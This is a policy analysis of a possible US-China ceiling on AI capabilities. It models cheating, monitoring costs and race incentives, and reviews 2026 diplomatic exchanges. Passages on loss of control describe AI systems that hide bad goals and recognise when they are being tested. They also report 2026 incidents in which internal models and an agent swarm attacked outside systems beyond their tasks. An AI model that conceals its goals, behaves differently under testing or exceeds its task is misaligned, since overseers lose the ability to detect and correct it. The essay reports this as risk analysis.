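With a 60% American share, obeying the agreement would be worth only 2.14 to China, which is 1.38 more than a race. A successful breakout would still be worth 3.2, because it would give China full control. China would therefore stand to gain more by cheating and lose less if caught, and it would be willing to pay less for monitoring.

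This matters for the argument that the United States has more to lose from a ceiling. The more confident the United States is that it would win a race, the less reason it has to trust China to obey a freeze, even if China also expects the United States to win. A freeze seems to favor the United States because it preserves the American lead, but China would have to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasts.

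The result depends on the pause not changing the two countries' shares, but a common ceiling probably would change them. In the worked example in "What it means for one country to lose more", the American share fell from 60% in a race to 45% under a ceiling. Putting those shares into Gan's two conditions, which Gan does not do, reverses which country is more tempted to cheat. The United States would gain only 1.08 by cooperating, while China would gain 1.92. To deter an American breakout on terms both countries would accept, China would need a response window of about 14.9 months, but Gan gives it 12, so the agreement could not start.

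Cheaper monitoring would help here as well. If it cost half as much, China would need only about seven and a half months. But the example shows that cheating is not a specifically Chinese problem, because whichever country loses more from a ceiling has more reason to break it.

### Why nearly equal rivals find agreement harder

In Gan's model, two countries have a harder time agreeing when they are equally strong, even though neither would have a lead to give up. A lead gives a country time to respond, because its rival has to catch up before getting ahead.

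If China were six months behind but had as much compute as the United States, it could catch up in 4.4 months without any spillover. Deterring a breakout would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at Gan's cost neither country would pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the agreement could begin.

Gan's main example probably makes China too weak. In it, China's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of American compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, so the figure should be about 11%. Under the square-root rule, Chinese research would then run at about 33% of the American speed, compared with 13% in Gan's example.

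Gan tests one follower a little weaker than this and one a little stronger, both starting six months behind. The weaker one catches up in 9.1 months, and the agreement lasts until month 8.0. The stronger one catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. With a realistic China as the follower, the United States might therefore have much less time than Gan's headline result suggests, at least if Chinese researchers use chips as well as American researchers do.

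When two countries have reached the same level, a breakout puts one of them ahead immediately. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. If a six-month lead were enough, two countries with equal compute could never sustain the agreement. If a 12-month lead were needed, they could sustain it until month 12.4, and if an 18-month lead were needed, until month 22.8.

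Under a common ceiling, the United States and China would enter this situation deliberately. Once China had caught up, neither country would have a capability lead to protect it, and each would have to watch the other closely.

China would be more exposed to cheating than the United States, because the United States would presumably still have more chips. Suppose China catches up after a year and has a ninth of American compute, and a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress. Extending Gan's formula to this case gives the United States about 16 months to answer a Chinese breakout and China about seven months to answer an American one. So although a common ceiling would take away the American lead in models, China would have good reason to ask for limits on American compute as well.

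### The security cost of inspections

Gan counts monitoring as an expense, but a government may worry more about what inspectors learn than about what they cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this worry is the main obstacle to arms control. Each side has to be open enough for the other to see that it is complying, but the same openness can show a rival where to strike or how weak a country's other forces are. If reassuring one side would take more openness than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

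Coe and Vaynman think the cost of inspections is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming. In Gan's example, monitoring already uses up more than half of each country's gain from cooperating on the first day. If Coe and Vaynman are right about the cost, Gan's agreement could last longer than 18.9 months, and the limit would instead be how much each government was willing to reveal.

Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

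Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit military aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Only inspectors could have told which kind a factory was making, and Britain would not admit them for fear of revealing how poorly prepared it was.

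Inspectors could count AI chips much as spies counted battleships, although they would need to get inside the buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately. It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for, since the same ones can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. To find out, inspectors might have to examine the computations the chips are running.

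#### American company data centers

American companies would most want to hide how they build their models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that careless verification could expose models, data and code. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft. Counting chips would reveal little sensitive information. But one way to check a company's account of its work is to repeat part of the work on other computers, which requires the company's code and data. Scher and Thiergart say this would take a facility that both countries trusted not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

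The damage from a leak would depend on the ceiling. Under a freeze, China could not legally use stolen methods to build better models, but those methods would make a breakout faster and leave the United States less time to respond. Under a common ceiling, a leak would help China legally reach the ceiling sooner, though that might take only about a year even without a leak. Under Plan A's publication rules, inspectors would have fewer secrets to leak.

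American data centers also handle private information for their customers, and Americans may object to inspections for reasons unrelated to China. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, one of the most common objections to Plan A was that tracking every AI chip would create something like a "global panopticon".

#### Chinese state facilities

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary countries. One has a free press, and civilian companies with no role in security own the sites subject to inspection. In the other, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspections are riskier for the second country, because more of its secrets are at the sites inspectors would visit and its rivals know less about it to begin with.

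By this test, China would usually give up more security than the United States, especially where state or military organizations run the computers. Inspectors might learn about other military programs, corruption or disagreements within the government. They would also find out how many working chips China has and how good the Chinese-made ones are. If the chips were few or poor, Beijing might feel as Britain did about its empty stores. The contrast is not absolute, since private companies such as Alibaba run data centers in China and American companies do military work.

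The United States would also need inspections more than China would. China can learn a good deal about American AI from the press and company publications, but the United States would have more trouble learning as much about China without sending people there. The Cold War had a similar imbalance. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favored inspections partly because it thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, while the Soviet Union resisted them.

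If that happened again, Washington would ask for more access than Beijing wanted to give. Each could call the arrangement unfair, the Americans because they had more valuable technology to lose and the Chinese because they had more state secrets to protect. These harms are hard to compare because a stolen training method loses its value as others discover it or the follower catches up, while the location of a military computing center can remain useful to an enemy for as long as the center stands.

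#### Checking compliance without revealing everything

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they did not want Soviet inspectors in America's most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

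Engineers are working on similar devices for AI. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared, without revealing that work. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues looked at several such approaches in 2025 and concluded that the technical ones still needed substantial research before they could withstand a determined government.

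Governments could begin with staff interviews and whistleblower programs, because these need little new technology. China would probably learn more about American laboratories this way than the United States would learn about Chinese ones, because people in China who report on their own government take a greater risk.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures in advance. If the two countries signed an agreement before better verification devices were ready, they would have to rely on inspectors with regular physical access to the chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to be necessary at first. Inspections would therefore expose the most in the early months of a ceiling, although in Gan's model that is when the countries need the least monitoring.

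## What a ceiling protects each country from

A ceiling would deny each country some of AI's possible benefits but would also remove two dangers, and a government has to weigh the benefits against the dangers. One danger is that the rival builds superintelligence first, which is a greater threat to the country that expects to lose a race. The other is that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. That would threaten both countries, though their governments may not take it equally seriously.

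### Insurance for the country that is behind

Leaving aside loss of control for now, suppose that building superintelligence first is worth 1 to a country, coming second is worth 0, and each country gets 0.5 if nobody builds it. If the United States has a 60% chance of winning, a race is worth 0.6 to the United States and 0.4 to China, so a ceiling would leave the United States 0.1 worse off and China 0.1 better off. If the American chance is 90%, both differences grow to 0.4.

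A ceiling would work like insurance for China, the follower. China would give up its small chance of winning in exchange for no longer facing a large chance of living under a much stronger rival. These averages probably understate the value of that trade, because most people will give up more than the average loss to avoid ruin. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes this point about two countries at rough parity, where both have reason to call off the race and keep what they have because either could lose.

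The insurance is worth less if coming second is bearable. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers or build a perfect missile defense, which would leave the loser without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to pass any breakthrough to the rival quickly. If coming second were worth 0.4, a race would have an expected value of 0.46 for a China with a 10% chance of winning, and a ceiling would gain it only 0.04.

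The protection also ends when the agreement does. If the agreement froze each country at its current level, China would still be behind when it entered the postponed race. A common ceiling would protect China for longer, because China would enter that race with better models and better odds than after a freeze.

### How likely loss of control is

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why developers might lose control of an AI they had trained carefully. Training rewards an AI for what it does, but developers mostly can't see why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training and very different behavior later. Recent models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes bad goals harder to find. A superintelligence could do enormous harm without being hostile, for example by using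 resources that people need.

A race makes this more likely. Building AI without much attention to safety is quicker, so the country that takes more risks may finish first. Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers in the two countries to work on the problem together.

Nobody can calculate the risk, and the estimates come mostly from surveys. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organizations, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies paused training and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. The incidents show that developers can fail to contain current models,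 but a government can't use them to determine whether the risk from superintelligence is 5% or 50%.

That range matters a great deal for the worked example in "What it means for one country to lose more". With equal development costs and a 10% risk remaining under the ceiling, the United States gained from the ceiling only if the risk from racing was above about 26%. If the ceiling removed all risk, that threshold would fall to about 18%. Even then, at a race risk of 15%, the United States would narrowly prefer to race, by 2.89 to 2.80.

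But Gan's formula gives a catastrophe a value of zero, and a government might consider extinction far worse than having nothing. On a scale where a safe race is worth 3.4 to the government, it would prefer the ceiling even at a 15% chance of catastrophe if it valued a catastrophe below −0.6.

### When a selfish country would stop

*The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, bases its whole argument on this possibility. A nuclear bomb mainly harms its target, and its owner need fear only the enemy's response. A superintelligence could work as well as its builders hoped and still escape their control, so the winner of the race would be the first to find out whether it was safe. If losing control would be bad enough, even a country that cares only about itself should stop.

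Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the mathematics. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Two countries each choose once, either to race or to pause and make safety the priority.
- The country with the greater capability is more likely to win if both make the same choice. Racing while the other pauses improves a country's chances.
- A winner that paused keeps control of its system. A winner that raced keeps control with probability *s*, which they set at 85%.
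- Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.
- If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a cost *C*, which can be greater than 1.

They base the 15% risk on surveys like the one above, though the surveys don't single out that number.

If its rival is pausing, a country does best to pause as well when:

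C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If its rival is racing, it does best to pause anyway when:

C ≥ sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ measures how uncertain the path to superintelligence is. When σ is low, even a small advantage in capability or speed is likely to decide the race.

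In one example, the winner of the race gets everything (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), and the United States has a 60% chance of winning. If China pauses, the United States should pause when *C* is at least 1.07, meaning that losing control is slightly worse than winning is good. If the United States pauses, China should pause only when *C* is at least 2.11. China, as the follower, is harder to persuade because cutting corners helps it more. It would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 75% by racing while the United States paused, whereas the United States would go from 60% to 87% by racing while China paused.

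The two formulas produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The table shows the values of *C* that lead to each one.

| American chance of winning | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: US pauses, China races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
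| 60% | below 2.11 | 2.11 to 6.89 | none | above 6.89 |
| 80% | below 2.95 | none | 2.95 to 3.14 | above 3.14 |
| 90% | below 0.97 | none | 0.97 to 3.66 | above 3.66 |

In the Trust column, each country would pause if it were confident that the other would, so the obstacle is suspicion. Such confidence doesn't help in the Preemption column. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places the United States and China in the equivalent of Preemption. It calls this the "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

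The thresholds fall when victory matters less or the outcome is harder to foresee. With the American chance still at 60%, China's threshold drops from 2.11 to 1.18 if *W* is 0.7, and to 1.11 if σ is 0.2. As racing gets more dangerous, a country would also join a rival's existing pause at a lower value of *C*. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI development as "a race to suicide". In this model, if a country that raced to victory always lost control, neither country would race, however highly it valued winning.

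Governments act on their own estimates of *C*. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and they cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is a poor guide to opinion in Beijing. Roussel and colleagues also concede that current investment suggests both powers still think racing is worth the risk.

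The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that each country chooses only once, acts as a single rational actor, and sees the same *C* as the other. An American president facing an election, for example, might value a short-term lead more than the country should.

### A ceiling that leaves no winner

Even with a pause, one country eventually wins in this model, only more safely, so the follower resists pausing. Under a ceiling, neither country would win while the agreement lasted, because nobody could build superintelligence.

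The next table, which is not from the paper, extends the model with that change. Each country gets 0.5 under the ceiling, as in the insurance example, and the race is again winner-takes-all with a 15% risk of losing control. The two middle columns set *C* at 1, so losing control is as bad as winning safely is good.

| American chance of winning | US gain from a ceiling | Chinese gain from a ceiling | US prefers the ceiling if C is |
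|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.23 | any value |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.31 | above 0.07 |
| 80% | −0.03 | 0.48 | above 1.20 |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.57 | above 1.77 |

Now the leader is more reluctant to accept a ceiling, and its reluctance grows with its lead. Protection from loss of control is worth more to the leader, because losing control would also destroy the prize it expected to win. With a 90% American chance of winning, that protection is worth about 0.29 to the United States and 0.17 to China. But the ceiling also removes a likely American victory, which is a loss of 0.4 for the United States and a gain of 0.4 for China. This outweighs the difference of about 0.12 in the value of protection.

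So which country values protection more depends on the agreement. China has more reason to refuse a pause that only makes the eventual race safer, while the United States has more reason to refuse a ceiling that prevents anyone from winning for a long time.

Either country would also be tempted to cheat. If it could race alone and be sure of winning, it would expect 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*, which is more than 0.5 if *C* is below about 2.3. The insurance therefore depends on the monitoring described in "Catching up and cheating under a ceiling".

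### Why Beijing might fear American laboratories most

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to worry about losing control of AI. The Chinese Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Party probably believes it has Chinese laboratories under control, so it would have more reason to fear an American company releasing a dangerous model too early under pressure from competitors and investors.

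This is an inference about what the Party thinks, and there is little direct evidence for it. In a speech launching a Chinese-led organization for cooperation on AI, President Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control. But the Center for American Progress notes that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways. Some leaders may not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

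Even if the argument is right, it gives Beijing a stronger reason to want limits on American companies than on Chinese ones. A government that trusts its own laboratories would see little danger in letting them continue. In the model's terms, it would believe that *s* was higher for China than for the United States, so it would need a larger *C* before it stopped.

China has no peaceful way to get this protection by itself. Washington can order American companies to slow down without a treaty, but Beijing can only bargain for such a slowdown, perhaps by accepting limits on its own companies. That makes a ceiling more valuable to China than its views on AI safety suggest.

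### McGuire's argument for a wider gap

McGuire doubts that Beijing would accept such a bargain now. In McGuire's view, China's priority is to avoid falling further behind, and it thinks it can close an eight-month gap. When the two governments discussed AI safety in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they blame the Soviet Union's concessions for weakening it.

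McGuire adds that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but nine months later their governments had signed two agreements.

That leaves Washington with three options. It could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope for good faith. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls, so that the American lead grew quickly. McGuire recommends the third, arguing that China would welcome even modest limits on the United States once it saw a wide and growing gap and considered American AI a serious threat. China would have little leverage in the talks but would probably comply, McGuire argues, because it would expect superior American models to detect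 any cheating.

In September 2026 McGuire also argued, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, that countries have signed strategic arms agreements either at overall parity or after one of them decided that it could not win. The SALT II and START treaties set equal limits on American and Soviet nuclear launchers. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles demanded more of the Soviet Union, which destroyed 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. It also did not cover sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the Americans were ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that his country could no longer afford the arms race.

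McGuire finds no case where the stronger side gave up its overall advantage, or where the weaker side accepted limits while it still hoped to win. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently second.

Some analysts think that Beijing already wants limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank very skeptical of arms control with China, give two reasons: China knows it is behind, so it gains by slowing everyone else down, and it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. McGuire could agree with much of this, since on both accounts China would want limits on its rival but refuse real limits on itself.

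The Soviet precedent may not hold for China. Gorbachev gave in partly because the race was ruining the Soviet economy. Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones do, and they earn money from models that are months behind, so China could fall far behind and still have reason to continue. *IAEA Solution* (2022) partly supports McGuire with a formal model in which a leader can persuade a follower not to compete if the follower is far enough behind. But this works only when small, near-term advances in AI bring little benefit, and their benefits are already large.

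Roussel and colleagues' model gives the opposite result, because a follower with a small chance of winning is the hardest to stop. But the model assumes that competing costs nothing, so a country with no hope of winning saves nothing by giving up. Whether maximum pressure would work therefore depends on how much it would cost China to stay in the race.

### How a wider gap could backfire

The United States would have less reason to sign the deal that maximum pressure is supposed to produce. In the example above, if it has a 60% chance of winning, it prefers a ceiling almost regardless of how bad losing control would be. With a 90% chance, it prefers a ceiling only if the harm from losing control is nearly twice the value of victory. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security website, likewise warns that a race for a lasting monopoly may lack the mutual vulnerability that some arms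 agreements relied on.

A country may do better to negotiate from far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a tight race would make any agreement unstable, because a country could break out and win too easily (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). A healthy lead would let the United States spend some of its time on safety and then set the terms of an international system. In Gan's model, a lead also gives a country time to respond to cheating, but it increases the incentive to cheat for a follower that expects to lose.

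Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leading country still wanting safety once it no longer needs anyone's agreement. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want it, since its stated goal is global dominance in AI. Washington would have to give up less under McGuire's version, because it would accept only modest limits and keep its lead. But modest limits might do little to prevent loss of control, which is the main danger a ceiling protects the United States from.

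China might also respond to a widening gap with force, and the more valuable the American lead, the more reason China would have to attack before it is complete. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that if superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, Chinese planners would have to choose between accepting permanent subordination and stopping the project. They might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons or limited strikes, hoping to avoid full nuclear retaliation.

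Rendall and colleagues consider whether a country would attack a rival to stop its AI program. Leaders may not believe in superintelligence until it is too late to act, and neither cyberattacks nor missiles would be certain to end the program. A country also seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and China might take a similar risk if it could see that American AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

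Maximum pressure therefore has to create a lead large enough for China to give up hope of winning, but not so alarming that China prefers to fight. Nobody knows whether any lead, including one of 18 or 24 months, would do both.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, judging by its public words and actions. They warn that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, a ceiling just below superintelligence would prevent little of what China now plans to do. China could still reject a lower ceiling, because its companies want to catch up with today's best commercial models.

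### An agreement that binds mostly the United States

Scher and Thiergart describe a future in which China gets limits on the United States while accepting few itself. They present it as plausible, not as their main prediction. An American company, working with the government, builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the system. China fears the Americans will use it to develop superintelligence and threatens war if they continue.

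To avoid a war that could turn nuclear, the two governments make an agreement that mostly restricts the United States. American AI development slows down, and China checks that it stays slow. Inspectors spend most of their time in the United States because China has too few chips to need much monitoring. The agreement might also give China the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains.

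This is McGuire's wide gap, but with more leverage for China. McGuire expects China to have little leverage because its AI is weak. In this scenario, its leverage comes from its armed forces, including nuclear weapons that American AI cannot yet disable. A superintelligence might later remove that threat, so China would have reason to make it early.

In relative terms, the United States would lose more under this ceiling than under almost any other. It would give up a race it was very likely to win, open its data centers to China, and perhaps pay as well. China would give up little and escape the outcome it feared most.

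The United States could still be right to sign, because the threat changes what would happen without a deal. In the earlier example, with a 90% chance of winning and *C* at 1, a peaceful race is worth 0.615 to the United States and a ceiling is worth 0.5, so without the threat it would refuse. If refusing might start a war that left it with nothing, it should sign when it thinks the chance of that war is above about 19%. An American government that thought China was bluffing would see the agreement as extortion.

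The arrangement would also be hard to keep one-directional, because it depends on China having few chips. If Chinese factories improved while American development stood still, China could eventually build what it had forbidden the United States to build. American negotiators would then need inspectors in Chinese data centers, and would be wise to secure that right at the start, while China still had few data centers.

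## How each side has described the bargain

The models in the last few sections need a value for winning the race and a value for losing control of AI, and neither government has published its estimate of either. Public statements are a poor substitute, but many have been made since September 2026, when slowing AI down became a serious political question in both countries. Critics in each country said that slowing down would benefit the other.

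### A slowdown paired with chip controls

The argument began on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

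He proposed three steps. First, leading companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, so he was not proposing a capability ceiling.

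Most of the anger was about what Amodei wrote on China. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because China would pull ahead if they slowed more. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad.

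The slowdown and the chip controls depend on each other. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But the American lead over China is only about three to nine months, so the United States cannot get that much time just by using up its lead. The rest would have to come from a longer lead, which tighter controls are supposed to create, or from China agreeing to slow down too. The controls would therefore provide much of the time for the slowdown by holding China back.

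Amodei insisted on the lead because he thought Chinese developers might take the risks American companies were trying to avoid, or might succeed and then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard doubts that any country could be sure of controlling AI that powerful, and points out that Amodei warns in the same essay that it could escape human control.

### How China answered

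China's foreign ministry was fairly restrained. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said two days later that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He did not say whether China would accept a limit.

*Global Times* was much harsher. In an editorial reported in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers, protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. But it also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The newspaper was therefore arguing that China should have a say in the rules, while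 accepting that the danger Amodei described is real.

The newspaper also quoted several Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans always assume that others will do to them what they would do to others.

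A state newspaper chose which experts to quote, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion, but their complaints are still informative. Guo objected to confrontation, the editorial to exclusion, and Xiang to pairing cooperation with chip controls. A treaty that bound both countries equally and eased the chip controls would answer all three objections.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on safety would look like when the United States wants it from China but also restricts China's access to compute. Lee thinks each government mainly wants to make sure the other cannot control a technology it depends on.

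China also had earlier reasons for suspicion. Anthropic had called for democracies to establish a "commanding lead" by 2028 in adoption and worldwide distribution as well as in the models. A few days before Amodei's essay, three American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States was seeking a monopoly.

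### How Washington answered

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there "because whoever wins AI wins".

Taken literally, this is the winner-takes-all race from "What a ceiling protects each country from", as seen by a leader who expects to win. In that example, the United States became much more reluctant to accept a ceiling as its chance of winning rose, even though the value of victory stayed the same. Trump's confidence may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a ceiling than the high value he puts on victory.

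House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they build but also thought it important to stay ahead. Johnson's point about competition counts against a moratorium that only Americans have to obey, but not obviously against one that also binds China.

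Leavy, who called the plan a gift to China, objected specifically to Amodei's proposal that models be tested before release and have an owner who could withdraw them if something went wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model that anyone may download, so Leavy expected such rules to suppress American open-weight models while Chinese ones spread through the developing world. That may be true of rules that apply only in the United States, but the same rules in a treaty would probably be harder on China, whose companies depend more on open-weight models.

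Many Americans in the industry disagreed with their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked Washington in July to build the capacity to pace AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Smith (2026) wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Americans needed to make China "properly scared" of AI. McGuire also wants to frighten Beijing, but with a growing American lead.

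### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, both governments claimed to have achieved stability at that meeting, but Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

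The second meeting, in Washington, took place less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed AI as one of the eight items. The two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set its next exchange for November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list included no limit on capability, training or chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

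*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries were negotiating over systems far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's list kept "AI".

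Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, explained the modest result in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, she said, but have also declared that AI matters for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to act aggressively together.

The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for more coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain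 under human control, but it didn't mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader deal, which neither Xinhua nor Bessent confirmed.

Earlier that day, Trump had spoken against AI regulation in front of the other leaders. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, while admitting that AI has some bad elements. The Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), or "Trump opposed 'globalist regulation' of AI", has "globalist" in place of "robust". If Anadolu is right, Trump was rejecting international limits specifically, just before meeting Xi. He would not welcome a capability ceiling under either wording.

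Bessent said a rule on military decisions was acceptable because it had "nothing to do with competition". He said American laboratories still needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US government had again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

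The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and, if Bessent is right, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this changes which country is ahead. We would expect this if fear of losing ground prevents larger agreements, but there are other explanations. Trump may not want limits on AI, regardless of who else accepts them. Diplomats also tend to start with easier issues. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made this point about farm trade and called AI and chip controls much more contentious.

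### Amodei's second essay and a reply

On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He welcomed the new incident channel with China and still wanted coordination on safety, but "while also holding the line on export controls". He continued to make the two requests together after two summits and a great deal of Chinese criticism.

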